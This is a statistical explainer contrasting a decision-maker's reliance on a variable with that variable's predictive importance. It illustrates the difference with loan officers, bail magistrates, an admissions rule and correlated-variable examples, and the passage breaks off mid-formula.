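# Reliance and predictive importance: measuring how much a decision-maker uses a variable

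## What reliance is and how it differs from predictive importance

Reliance is the extent to which someone's decisions depend on a particular piece of information. An investigator measures it by replacing that information with uninformative values, leaving everything else about each case unchanged, and seeing how much the decisions change. Predictive importance is the amount by which a variable improves the prediction of a stated target. People often call both "variable importance", but a correct answer about one can be badly wrong about the other. Accusations of bias usually concern reliance. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) starts from questions such as whether judges are more lenient towards women and whether Harvard's admissions officers discriminate against Asian applicants. The remedy depends on the answer, because retraining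 judges helps only if they are responding to sex.

### Three questions about a loan officer

A loan officer at a bank reviews applications that list each applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job and postal code. The decision, D, is whether the officer approves or refuses the application. The outcome, O, is whether an applicant who gets a loan later repays or defaults, which the officer does not choose. X stands for the variable under study, here the postal code, and W for the other recorded variables. The officer's average decision for applicants with X=x and W=w is f(x,w). If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, f is an approval rate, so f(x,w)=0.7 means that the officer approves seven in ten applicants with that postal code and those other details.

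Someone studying the postal code might want to know any of these things:

- Does it help predict repayment?
- Does it help predict what the officer will decide?
- Would the officer's decisions change if the postal code on the form were different?

The questions about predicting repayment (O) and the officer's decision (D) are both about predictive importance. Only the last question is about reliance.

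Suppose the officer reads only the income line. Rich and poor applicants tend to live in different places, so the postal code predicts approvals, and probably repayment too. But if a colleague blacked out every postal code, none of the officer's decisions would change. The postal code is a proxy for income, meaning that it carries information about income because the two are correlated. Suppose a second officer refuses everyone who fills in the form in green ink. This officer relies heavily on ink colour, even though it doesn't predict repayment.

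The difference between reliance and predictive importance can decide a lawsuit. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a moving company whose hiring system takes in both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with who gets hired. If the system selects on lifting ability, the company may have a "business necessity" defence against a charge of discrimination. The correlation between gender and hiring can't establish whether it does, but the system can be tested by replacing every woman's recorded gender with a random value. If the system uses lifting ability alone, the share of women it approves will not change.

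"Does X help predict?" is itself ambiguous. The postal code might predict approvals quite well on its own but add nothing for a forecaster who already knows the applicant's income. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which are associated with a disease, or which could be left out without worsening the best possible prediction. No single importance score measures both. In the same paper, two standard methods ranked the leading variables differently on one data set of daily bike rentals.

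Predictive importance and reliance are both measured with a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the squared difference. If a forecaster puts the chance of approval at 0.7 and the officer approves, the loss is 0.3 squared, or 0.09; if the officer refuses, it is 0.49. A variable has predictive importance when having it lowers the average loss. To measure reliance, we keep one rule, f, fixed. We calculate the loss between its output and the recorded decisions D, then give each applicant the postal code of another randomly drawn applicant (scrambling) and calculate the loss again.

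Which measure is more useful depends on what the person asking intends to do. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub and treated it as the bank's rule. They then ranked each applicant's features with two versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. One version breaks the correlations between features, so it credits only features that appear in the model's formula. The other keeps the correlations, so it also gives some credit to features that merely vary along with those. When they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another, the predicted risk of default fell far faster under the ranking that broke the correlations. That ranking is therefore more useful to a refused applicant who wants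 to know what to change.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that kept the correlations found more of those genes. A biologist in that position does not care which genes one particular model uses. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes the same distinction between explaining a specific model, such as a credit provider's, and using a model to learn about nature.

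### Three levels of access

How well anyone can answer the reliance question depends on what they can get at.

Sometimes the investigator can read the rule. If a bank publishes a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt, the investigator can easily check whether postal code is on it. But the scorecard alone does not give the amount of reliance, since an item with a large weight changes few decisions if nearly all applicants have the same value for it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "white-box access" for full access to a system, including its weights and the freedom to retrain it. An investigator with this access to a large neural network may still have billions of numbers and no readable rule.

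In other situations the investigator cannot see the rule but can submit new cases, such as two loan applications that differ only in the postal code. Datta and colleagues call complete control over the inputs and a full view of the outputs black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors of AI systems should have at least this much access, and that the method suits software better than people. Auditing a firm's hiring staff the same way would require everyone involved in hiring to judge a set of test applications. This would be slow, and staff who know they are being tested can misreport whom they would hire.

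Researchers studying people get around this by hiding the test. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The chapter treats such experiments as tests of whether a decision-maker directly uses race, but notes that a name only signals race and may also signal social class.

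The same design works on current AI models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports an experiment that changes one feature of a scenario at a time and records whether the model's decision changes and whether its stated reasons acknowledge the edit. The two are recorded separately because a decision-maker's stated reasons may not match what moved its decision. The researchers picked cases in which each edit could plausibly matter, so they note that a high rate of changed decisions shows that a variable can govern a decision, but not how often it does. Measuring reliance also requires knowing how often, because reliance is an average over the cases that the decision-maker ordinarily sees.

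Often neither method is possible, and only records of past decisions are available. The loan officer may have retired, or the decision-maker may be a court, which will not rule on invented cases. Researchers then usually fit a surrogate model to the recorded decisions and study it in place of the person or system that made them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, took this approach to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not run COMPAS itself, so they studied models that predicted its published scores.

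In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted models to the bail rulings of each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 cases in all, and measured how important each variable was to the models' predictions. Age ranked high for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12. Strictly, these rankings show what helps a model predict the magistrates' rulings, though the paper presents them as showing what the magistrates consider. The difference matters because magistrates can use information that the models don't have. The researchers went back to the hearing records for 100 of the rulings that none of their good models could reproduce. The cause was always a mistake on a form, events outside the county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate knew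 but no database field recorded, such as how violent an assault had been.

If such details are correlated with age, a surrogate model will attribute their effect to age. Manchanda and colleagues recognised this problem and removed the unexplainable rulings, about 18% of the total, before ranking the variables. I doubt this fully solves the problem, since unrecorded details can also sway rulings that a model predicts correctly.

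The same caution applies to f, because f(x,w) shows what the officer would do with a different postal code only if W includes everything else the officer responds to that varies with postal code. Suppose the officer responds to the applicant's accent, which varies with postal code but isn't recorded on any form. Then f changes with postal code even if the officer never looks at the postal code.

Auditors do not always use the best access they could have. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the city's 2023 rules call for selection rates by sex and race, calculated from historical data, and allow test cases only when there is too little historical data. But an auditor could simply query a hiring tool, since it is software. Selection rates suit a law about unequal results, but they cannot show reliance on sex,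 because the moving company's system would produce unequal rates even if it used only lifting ability.

### Where the term comes from

The scrambling idea goes back to random forests, a prediction method in which many decision trees vote, each grown on a random part of the data. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proposed a way to see which variables a forest uses. For each tree, the method takes the cases left out when the tree was grown, shuffles one variable's values among them, and runs them through the tree. It then counts how much more often the forest's vote is wrong than it was without the shuffling. In one example, a forest classified members of Congress as Republican or Democratic by their votes on 16 issues, and shuffling the votes on a single issue tripled the error.

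Breiman called the result "variable importance", but it worked like a measure of how much the forest used each variable. In a data set on diabetes, variable 8 ranked second, although adding it to the top variable cut the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. The two variables carried overlapping information, and the forest used both. *Permutation importance*, as statisticians now call the method, remains the best known of its kind, according to *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such measures.

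Datta and colleagues applied the idea to automated decisions in 2016. They replaced an input with random draws and measured how the system's outputs changed, whether or not the outputs became less accurate. Fisher and colleagues (preprint 2018, journal article 2019) kept accuracy in the definition and extended Breiman's measure to any fixed prediction model. They called it "model reliance" because "variable importance" had come to cover work on how the world behaves as well as work on how models predict, and they meant only how models predict. They also set aside the common practice of refitting a model without the variable and comparing the errors, because that compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the variable.

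Vebman's paper, written in 2023 and posted in 2024, extends the measure to human decision-makers. The definition hardly changes, but f and the target mean different things. For Fisher and colleagues, f is a model that the analyst already has, and the loss compares its predictions with the outcome it is meant to predict. For Vebman, the target is the person's own decision, and f is that person's average decision given the recorded variables, which Vebman calls an "oracle". The analyst doesn't have the oracle and must estimate it from past behaviour, as Vebman does for how often US Supreme Court Justices interrupt the lawyers who appear before them.

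### Reliance on AI advice

Researchers who study how people work with AI use "reliance" differently, to mean how far a person follows an AI system's recommendations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, and under-reliance means following it less often.

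Both senses can apply to the same case. If the loan officer's screen shows a software recommendation, that recommendation is one more variable, and scrambling it across applicants would show how much the approvals depend on it. The measure that Guo and colleagues propose requires the officer's own verdict from before seeing the recommendation, which loan files rarely contain, and it leaves out every application on which the officer and the software agree.

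## Choosing a measure of reliance

An investigator who scrambles a variable must choose how to score a wrong prediction, whether to subtract the baseline error or divide by it, and where the replacement values should come from. These choices can change which variable ranks highest or which judge looks most biased. Most of the options are based on two average errors.

### Scrambled loss and baseline loss

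Suppose a loan officer's applicants come in equal numbers from two postal codes, north and south, and all have the same income and debts. The officer approves 90% of the northern applicants and 30% of the southern ones, so f is 0.9 for north and 0.3 for south.

The baseline loss, b, is the average error of f before any scrambling. For a northern applicant f predicts 0.9, so the squared error is 0.01 when the officer approves (nine times in ten) and 0.81 when the officer refuses, which averages 0.09. The average for southern applicants is 0.21, so b is 0.15. Nobody with the same file could do better under squared error, so b measures how unpredictable the officer is to someone who has only the recorded variables.

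To get the scrambled loss, r, we scramble the postal codes and compare each recorded decision with f's prediction for the altered form. Half the time the new code matches the old one, and the average error is still 0.15. When a northern applicant gets a southern code, f predicts 0.3, although the officer approves northern applicants nine times in ten, and the average error is 0.45. When a southern applicant gets a northern code, the average error is 0.57. Averaged over all pairings, r is 0.33, so r − b is 0.18.

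In symbols, let D, X and W belong to one case, let X′ be the value of X from an independently drawn case, let L be the loss, and let E stand for the average over all such pairs:

b = E[ L(D, f(X,W)) ]

r = E[ L(D, f(X′,W)) ]

Vebman calls r itself the reliance. Subtracting b gives a scale on which zero means no reliance, at least under squared loss.

### What the difference measures

With squared loss, r − b has a simple meaning. The error on a scrambled case splits into two parts:

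D − f(X′,W) = [D − f(X,W)] + [f(X,W) − f(X′,W)]

The first bracket is the officer's departure from their own average, and the second is the change in the average decision that scrambling produces. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The square of the first bracket averages to b. The product averages to zero, because the officer's departures cancel out among applicants with the same X and W, and X′ comes from an unrelated applicant. That leaves

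r − b = E[ (f(X,W) − f(X′,W))² ]

So r − b is the mean squared change in the average decision. In the example, half the pairings move the approval rate by 0.6, so the mean squared change is 0.36/2 = 0.18, as before. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity for a model that predicts perfectly. The derivation only requires f to be the true average decision, however erratic the officer is.

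A square can't be negative, so r is never below b. Vebman's Proposition 6 proves this differently. Under squared error, no forecast made from X, X′ and W is more accurate than f(X,W), so a forecast that uses X′ in place of X can't be either. The proposition also shows that r = b exactly when f(X,W) equals the average decision given W alone, meaning that the average decision does not depend on X once W is known.

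The average of a yes/no decision determines its whole distribution, since an approval rate of 0.7 means 70% approvals and 30% refusals, but scores with the same average can be distributed differently. Suppose an official gives every defendant from one district a risk score of 5, and gives those from another district 1 or 9 with equal chance. The average is 5 in both districts, so r = b, although the official treats the districts differently. Ewald and colleagues prove a related result for drop-and-refit importance, the rise in error when an analyst refits a model without the variable. With the best possible models, a non-zero value shows that the variable and the target are related given the other variables. A value of zero shows that there is no such relationship if the loss is cross-entropy (a penalty based on the probability the model gave to what happened), but it doesn't show this if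 the loss is squared error.

This assumes that f(X′,W) exists. Scrambling might pair a postal code with an income that nobody living there has, and then no past decision shows what the officer would do. Vebman therefore requires overlap, which means that every combination of X and W that scrambling can produce must also occur among real cases. If X and W are each 0 or 1 and are never equal, overlap fails, because X′ equals W in about half of the scrambled cases. The investigator could assign f any value in those cases, and r would depend on that choice.

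### The link to conditional statistical parity

Proposition 6 ties reliance to a standard from the literature on fair algorithms. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the detention of defendants before trial. They describe conditional statistical parity as the requirement that, among defendants who are alike on a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors, each racial group has the same detention rate. If X is race and W holds the legitimate factors, the requirement is

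E[D | X, W] = E[D | W]

which is the condition for r = b. For yes/no decisions, then, a test of whether r equals b is a test of conditional statistical parity. Fisher and colleagues had noted only that the two ideas are related. Vebman suggests applying the test to university admissions, and points out that it works with any method of estimating f, whereas a regression coefficient on race depends on the form of the regression.

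The equivalence holds only if W contains all the legitimate factors and nothing else. Suppose an officer decides by postal code alone, in a city where race and postal code are correlated, and let X now be the applicant's race. If W includes postal code, r equals b and the officer passes. If W includes only income and debts, and race still predicts postal code among applicants who match on both, r exceeds b and the officer fails. Both results are correct, and choosing between them requires judging whether postal code is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of such criteria, warns that decision-makers can exploit this freedom, and recommends leaving the list of legitimate factors to domain experts or legal officers. Fisher and colleagues likewise call the criterion superficial if the list is too long. A short list doesn't remove the difficulty,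 because legitimate factors that have no correlation with race are hard to find, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe.

Parity on a short list of legitimate factors can even require a decision-maker to use race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which detention rule best trades off violent crime prevented against the cost of detention while satisfying parity. The rule detains anyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold that depends on the defendant's race as well as on the legitimate factors. If prior convictions are the only legitimate factor, two defendants with the same convictions and estimated risk can get different decisions because of their race. An investigator who holds only convictions fixed will find no reliance on race under this rule, but one who holds fixed every input except race will usually find some. Accusations of direct discrimination are normally about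 the second kind of reliance, so W should usually include as much as the records allow.

### Difference or ratio

Fisher and colleagues define reliance as r/b. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. They chose a ratio so that results could be compared across problems with different units. For example, measuring a target in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the squared error by a million but does not change the ratio. They also list advantages of using the difference, r − b. Its sampling error is easier to work out, it is more stable when b is small, and dividing it by the variance of the target removes the units. For yes/no decisions, the error has the same units in every problem, so the main argument for the ratio does not apply.

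Within one decision-maker, b is the same for every variable, so r, r − b and r/b all put the variables in the same order. They can disagree badly when the comparison is between decision-makers. Take three loan officers and their reliance on postal code:

| Officer | b | r | r − b | r/b | Combined error when only this officer's postal codes are scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
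| B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.39 |

Scrambling shifts the average decisions of A and B by the same amount. B's ratio is three times as large only because B is easier to predict. C's decisions shift the most, yet C has the lowest ratio.

The value of b often depends mainly on the quality of the file. If A gives weight to what applicants say in unrecorded interviews, those judgements look like noise and raise A's baseline. If the bank started recording the interviews, b would fall and the ratio would rise, even if A treated postal codes exactly as before. For an officer who follows a fixed rule on recorded variables, b is zero and the ratio is undefined.

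The last column of the table illustrates Vebman's Proposition 10. If we treat all three officers as one decision-maker and add up their errors, the total before any scrambling is 0.27. If we then scramble only one officer's postal codes, that officer's r replaces their b in the sum, so the total changes by r − b. Since the starting total is the same for every officer, ranking officers by the new total gives the same order as ranking them by r − b. Vebman presents this as a justification of Fisher and colleagues' normalisation by the baseline, but the result supports only subtracting b, not dividing by it.

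The proposition requires the combined loss to be a sum of individual losses, which is natural for a bank counting its mispredicted decisions. If C handled ten times as many applications as A, the bank would probably want to weight the sum.

Subtraction also has a limitation, which depends on the loss. With squared loss or cross-entropy, f is the best available forecast, so b is the lowest achievable average error. Vebman points out that this isn't true of every loss. Under absolute error, for instance, the best forecast for someone whom the officer approves 90% of the time is 1, but f gives 0.9. Scrambling can then lower the average error even when f is exactly right, and a negative r − b can't sensibly be read as an amount of reliance.

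### How reliance depends on the caseload

Two judges can apply the same rule and still differ in r − b, because reliance is an average over the cases that each of them sees. For a yes/no variable, Fisher and colleagues' Proposition 19 separates the ingredients. Let the effect of X at a given w be f(1,w) − f(0,w), the gap in the average decision between the two values of X. Multiplying their formula through by b turns the ratio into a difference:

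r − b = Var(X) × (m₀² + v₀ + m₁² + v₁)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the effect among cases with X = 1, and m₀ and v₀ are those among cases with X = 0. Var(X) is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with X = 1, and is largest, at 0.25, when the cases divide evenly. The formula follows from the mean squared change. Scrambling changes nothing unless it replaces a 0 with a 1 or a 1 with a 0, and each kind of replacement has probability p(1 − p). The average of a squared effect is its squared mean plus its variance.

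Suppose half of a judge's defendants are women, and the judge detains men 10 percentage points more often than women in every kind of case. Reliance on sex is 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.005. A colleague with the same mix of defendants detains men 30 points more often than women in violent cases and 30 points less often in the rest, and violent cases make up half of the total for each sex. This colleague's average effect is zero, so a simple comparison of detention rates for men and women would show no difference. But the variance of the effect is 0.09, and reliance is 0.045, nine times that of the first judge. Fisher and colleagues note that, similarly, a medical treatment with no effect on average can still matter for predicting recovery if it helps some patients more than others.

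If the first judge moved to a court where only 5% of defendants were women, Var(X) would drop from 0.25 to 0.0475 and reliance would fall to about a fifth of what it was, though the judge would treat any particular defendant exactly as before. The lower figure correctly reflects how many decisions sex affects in that court. But it is misleading as a comparison of the two judges' attitudes, so an investigator making that comparison should evaluate both judges on the same cases or report the effects alongside r − b.

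Fisher and colleagues interpret the formula causally, with the effect being what would happen if X alone changed. That interpretation fails if the decision-maker responds to something unrecorded that varies with X, such as the accent in the earlier example. The formula is still arithmetically correct, but the "effect" is then only a difference between averages.

When f is a weighted sum of the variables, the calculation is even shorter. If β is the weight on X, scrambling X changes f by β(X − X′), which has mean square 2β²Var(X). Measuring X in months instead of years divides β by 12 and multiplies the variance by 144, so reliance stays the same. Vebman stresses this advantage in the study of Supreme Court interruptions. Comparing the regression coefficients for a lawyer's experience and gender is meaningless because they have different units, with experience measured per previous argument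 before the Court, but their reliance values share a scale.

### Change in output or change in accuracy

Some measures, such as Datta and colleagues', do not depend on accuracy. *LUCID* (2026), a paper on explaining prediction models, likewise defines permutation importance as the average discrepancy between the original prediction and the prediction made after replacing a variable's value.

Under squared loss, and with f the true average decision, the change in output and the change in accuracy are the same number. They can differ when f is wrong. Suppose an officer approves 60% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, in equal numbers, and a badly fitted surrogate model reverses the rates. The surrogate's baseline loss is 0.28. Scrambling the postal code lowers the loss to 0.26, because half the time the surrogate receives the wrong code and so gives the right rate. Reliance is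 therefore −0.02 when measured by accuracy, but +0.02 when measured by the mean squared change in output, which happens to be the true figure for the officer.

Fisher and colleagues discuss such cases, where the ratio is below 1, and show that there is usually a better model that doesn't rely on the variable. Here, a surrogate that predicts 0.5 for everyone would have a loss of 0.25.

If an investigator can query the system, f is known and the change in output is enough, so no target is needed. With a surrogate, it makes sense to calculate both measures. The change in output alone would not show that the surrogate had the officer's decisions backwards, but a gap between the two measures that is too large to be chance shows that f is wrong somewhere.

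The way a change is scored also matters. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If scrambling moves one officer's approval rate by 0.1 for every applicant, and moves another's by a full 1 for one applicant in a hundred, the mean squared change is 0.01 for both. The mean absolute change is 0.1 for the first officer and 0.01 for the second. With cross-entropy, r − b is the average number of extra bits needed to record the decisions using a code built for the scrambled forecasts. It becomes infinite if f gives zero probability to something the decision-maker did, so it is useless for fixed rules. Vebman also describes a loss that weighs decisions by their consequences, which brings in a view about what the decision-maker should do.

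### Where the replacement values come from

So far the replacement value has come from any other case. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps X only between cases with the same W. Their example is a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth. Older people tend to be wealthier, so someone might want to know how much the model relies on information in wealth that age does not supply.

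The two versions can give very different results. Suppose an officer decides by postal code alone, approving every northern applicant and refusing every southern one. Half the applicants live in each area. Incomes are either high or low, and 90% of high earners live in the north while 90% of low earners live in the south. Scrambling postal codes among all applicants changes half the decisions. Scrambling them only among applicants with the same income changes 18%, because most of those applicants already share a postal code. If the 90% rises to 99%, the conditional figure drops to 2%, even though the officer still uses only the postal code.

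The conditional figure is therefore much too low as a measure of what the officer uses. Its advantage is that it avoids combinations of values that don't occur in the data. Borgonovo and colleagues argue that unrestricted scrambling is flawed because it creates impossible people, such as retired children, and forces a model to extrapolate to them. This objection is serious when f is a surrogate fitted to past records. It is weaker when the investigator can show the altered case to the real decision-maker, though an officer who sees an absurd form may suspect fraud and react to that.

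Under overlap, both versions are zero exactly when f does not vary with X among cases with the same W. An investigator who only wants to know whether there is any reliance can therefore use the conditional version and stay within the data. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) gives another reason to do so. Its method estimates both the target and how X varies with the other variables, and it can identify an irrelevant variable if either estimate is accurate. The practical difficulty is finding cases with matching values of W. When X and W are independent, the two versions are equal.

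Vebman also mentions a worst-case version, which gives every case the same value of X, chosen to make the error as large as possible. The result does not depend on how common each value is, which could help when the caseload is about to change. But it can depend entirely on a value that hardly ever occurs. If an officer refuses everyone from one tiny village, giving every applicant that village's postal code turns every approval into a refusal, and the worst-case figure is at least as large as if the officer had decided every application by postal code.

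### Fitting the model again without the variable

Drop-and-refit importance needs no replacement values. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), a paper on testing whether variables matter, defines it as the average loss of the model refitted without the variable minus that of the full model. Fisher and colleagues object that a comparison of two models describes neither. In their own study of the COMPAS risk score, for example, refitting without race and sex gave a loss 0.94 times as large as before. The smaller model predicted better, which is evidence about fitting models to limited data but shows very little about COMPAS.

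In theory, the two measures differ only by a factor of 2 under squared loss. Suppose both models are perfect, so that the full one gives f(X,W) and the reduced one gives the average decision for each W. The rise in error from using the reduced model is then the average variance of f among cases with the same W. Conditional scrambling compares two independent draws of f from cases with the same W, and their mean squared difference is twice that variance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proves the equivalence and includes a factor of ½ in the scrambling measure to make the two equal. *Semi-knockoffs* omits the ½, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

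Drop-and-refit thus has the same weakness as conditional scrambling. If income closely predicts the postal code, a model without the postal code can predict the decisions of the officer who reads only postal codes nearly as well as a model that includes it. Fisher and colleagues' objection also applies whenever the models are imperfect, as models fitted to a few thousand decisions always are.

### An admissions rule worked by hand

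Vebman's worked example shows how far these measures can diverge even for a rule that fits on one line. An admissions officer admits an applicant if

−2(race) + sex + score/5 − 2.2 ≥ 0

Race and sex are each coded 0 or 1. Half the applicants have race = 1, and 30% have sex = 1. The score is the sum of ability and effort, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10. The sum averages 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Vebman uses the rule to study incomplete survey data, but a few multiplications are enough for the full pool of applicants.

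An applicant with race = 0 and sex = 1 needs a score of at least 6. Applicants with race = 0 and sex = 0 would need a score of 11, and those with race = 1 would need 16 or more, but scores that high are impossible. So the officer admits only applicants with race = 0, sex = 1 and a score of 6 or higher. About 85.6% of applicants score that high. The three variables are independent, so the officer admits 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.856, or 12.8%, of applicants.

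Scrambling a variable changes a decision only if the applicant meets the other two conditions and the new value falls on the other side of the line:

- **Sex.** 42.8% of applicants have race = 0 and a high enough score. A random replacement changes sex with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The product is 18.0%.
- **Race.** 25.7% have sex = 1 and a high enough score, and a replacement changes race half the time. That makes 12.8%.
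- **Score.** 15% have race = 0 and sex = 1. A replacement moves the score across the line with probability 2 × 0.856 × 0.144 = 0.247, which gives 3.7%.

Because the rule is fixed, b is zero, and r − b is simply the share of decisions that change. The ratio is undefined for all three variables. The other measures look like this:

| Variable | Coefficient | Decisions changed by scrambling | Decisions changed in the worst case | Rise in squared error after refitting without it |
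|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 18.0% | 29.9% | 0.090 |
| Race | −2 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0.064 |
| Score | 0.2 per point | 3.7% | 12.8% | 0.019 |

Race has the largest coefficient but ranks second. Cutting its coefficient from −2 to −1 would not change any decisions, because −1 is still enough to exclude everyone with race = 1. Race can also affect fewer decisions, since the officer refuses the 70% of applicants with sex = 0 regardless of their race.

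Race and score tie on the worst-case measure, because giving everyone a failing score overturns every admission, and so does giving everyone race = 1. Score gets a low figure under ordinary scrambling because most applicants pass the threshold anyway, which does not affect the worst-case measure.

The refitting column is exactly half the scrambling column, as expected in theory for independent variables under squared loss. This relation no longer holds if the analyst counts wrong yes/no predictions instead. Without either sex or race, the best prediction is still refusal for everyone, which is wrong for the 12.8% whom the officer admits. Sex and race are therefore equally important when measured by refitting, but scrambling sex changes 18.0% of the decisions and scrambling race changes 12.8%.

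## When reliance and predictive importance come apart

The variables in the admissions example were independent, and scrambling and refitting ranked them in the same order. Correlated variables are harder to assess, because a variable can predict nearly every decision without affecting any of them. A variable that does affect every decision can also seem unnecessary for predicting them.

### Two correlated variables and three rules

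Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income (X1) and savings (X2), each standardized to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, so the best guess of an applicant's savings from their income is 0.9 × income, with an error variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The same holds for guessing income from savings.

Rule A scores applicants on income alone, rule B on savings alone, and rule C on half of each. Every score also includes random noise that is unrelated to either variable. With squared loss, four measures of the importance of income come out as follows:

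| Measure for income (X1) | Rule A: X1 | Rule B: X2 | Rule C: ½X1 + ½X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by income alone | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rise in loss after scrambling | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss after conditional scrambling | 0.38 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Rise in loss after drop-and-refit | 0.19 | 0 | 0.048 |

The first row shows the variance of the best forecast of the score from income alone. Under rule A that forecast is X1, with a variance of 1. Under rule B it is 0.9X1, with a variance of 0.81. Under rule C it is 0.5X1 plus half of 0.9X1, or 0.95X1, with a variance of about 0.90. Before noise, the scores have a variance of 0.95 under rule C and 1 under the other rules, so income accounts for 95% of the pre-noise variance under rule C, compared with 81% under rule B.

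The second row uses the earlier formula for weighted sums, 2β²Var(X), where β is the rule's weight on income. For a standardized variable this is 2β², so weights of 1, 0 and ½ give 2.00, 0 and 0.50. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the corresponding formula for any linear model fitted by least squares, and it does not include the correlation between the variables.

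Conditional scrambling replaces each applicant's income with that of another applicant who has the same savings. Among such applicants, income has a variance of only 0.19, so the mean squared difference between two of their incomes is 0.38, and the loss rises by 0.38β². After drop-and-refit, the new model uses 0.9X2 in place of X1. Its extra error is β(X1 − 0.9X2), which has a variance of 0.19β².

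The first row differs little between the rules because it measures how much information income carries about the score, whatever the source. Under rule B, all of that information comes through savings. If the noise has a variance of 1, the correlation between income and score is 0.71 under rule A, 0.64 under rule B and 0.68 under rule C, so plots of score against income would look much alike. The second row differs clearly between the rules because scrambling income breaks its link with savings. The scrambled income can then affect the score only through the rule's own weight on income.

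The last two rows correctly give zero for rule B, but they understate how much rule A uses income, as conditional scrambling did for the officer who decided by postal code alone. If the correlation rises to 0.99, rule A's figures in those rows fall to 0.04 and 0.02, while the second row stays the same.

### Predictive but unused

Rule B's treatment of income is the simplest case in which the two measures differ. Income is a proxy here, as postal code was in the example of the loan officer who read only the income line.

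Any measure that looks at one variable by itself is misleading here. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this kind of measure marginal importance and warns that it can be substantial for a variable that adds nothing once the others are known. The investigator can detect the problem by giving the forecaster the applicants' savings as well. Income then stops improving the forecast.

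Some importance scores built into prediction software have the same flaw, but it is harder to see. Random forests often come with a score that credits a variable each time a tree uses it to split the cases. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider two identical variables, one of which determines the outcome. Some trees split on one and some on the other, so both get credit, and how much each gets depends on how the software breaks ties.

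The first row still matters to someone complaining about unequal results. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires decisions to be statistically independent of a protected trait such as race. Raskutti and colleagues point out that this means the trait must have no marginal importance. If X1 were such a trait, rule B would violate demographic parity without using X1.

### Used but replaceable

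Suppose a nurse decides which patients to send to a doctor by averaging the readings of two thermometers. The readings nearly always agree, so a forecaster who sees only one of them can predict the nurse's decisions almost perfectly. Each thermometer will score low on both drop-and-refit and conditional scrambling. Yet if one thermometer started giving random readings, many of the nurse's decisions would change.

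Rule C has the same structure. Refitting without income raises the loss by 0.048, and so does refitting without savings, but refitting without both raises it by 0.95. A small increase for each variable and a large one for the pair indicates that the variables are substitutes, which an investigator who removes only one variable at a time will miss.

Raskutti and colleagues take rule C to the limit in which income and savings are always equal. Neither variable then adds information to the other, but the rule still depends on both, since changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the score from 0 to 1. In that limit, rules A, B and C give every real applicant the same average score, so no record of past decisions could show which rule the bank follows. To find out, someone would have to submit an application in which income and savings differ.

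Drop-and-refit is useful for deciding whether the hospital could stop buying one of the thermometers. But what happens when a thermometer goes wrong depends on reliance, which only scrambling measures.

### Used but unrelated to the outcome

A teacher marking scholarship essays unintentionally gives higher marks for neat handwriting. The scholarship is meant for students who will do well at university, and neatness is unrelated to later grades or to the quality of the essay. If neatness is standardized and has a weight of ½ in the mark, scrambling it raises the error in predicting the marks by 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

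Suppose an investigator treats the marks as forecasts of university grades and measures how much accuracy they lose after scrambling neatness among the students. The loss is exactly zero, because a student's own neatness adds random error to the forecast, and another student's neatness adds the same amount.

A formula from Fisher and colleagues shows why. For a rule that adds up X1 and X2 with weights β1 and β2, and for any target T, scrambling X1 raises the squared error by

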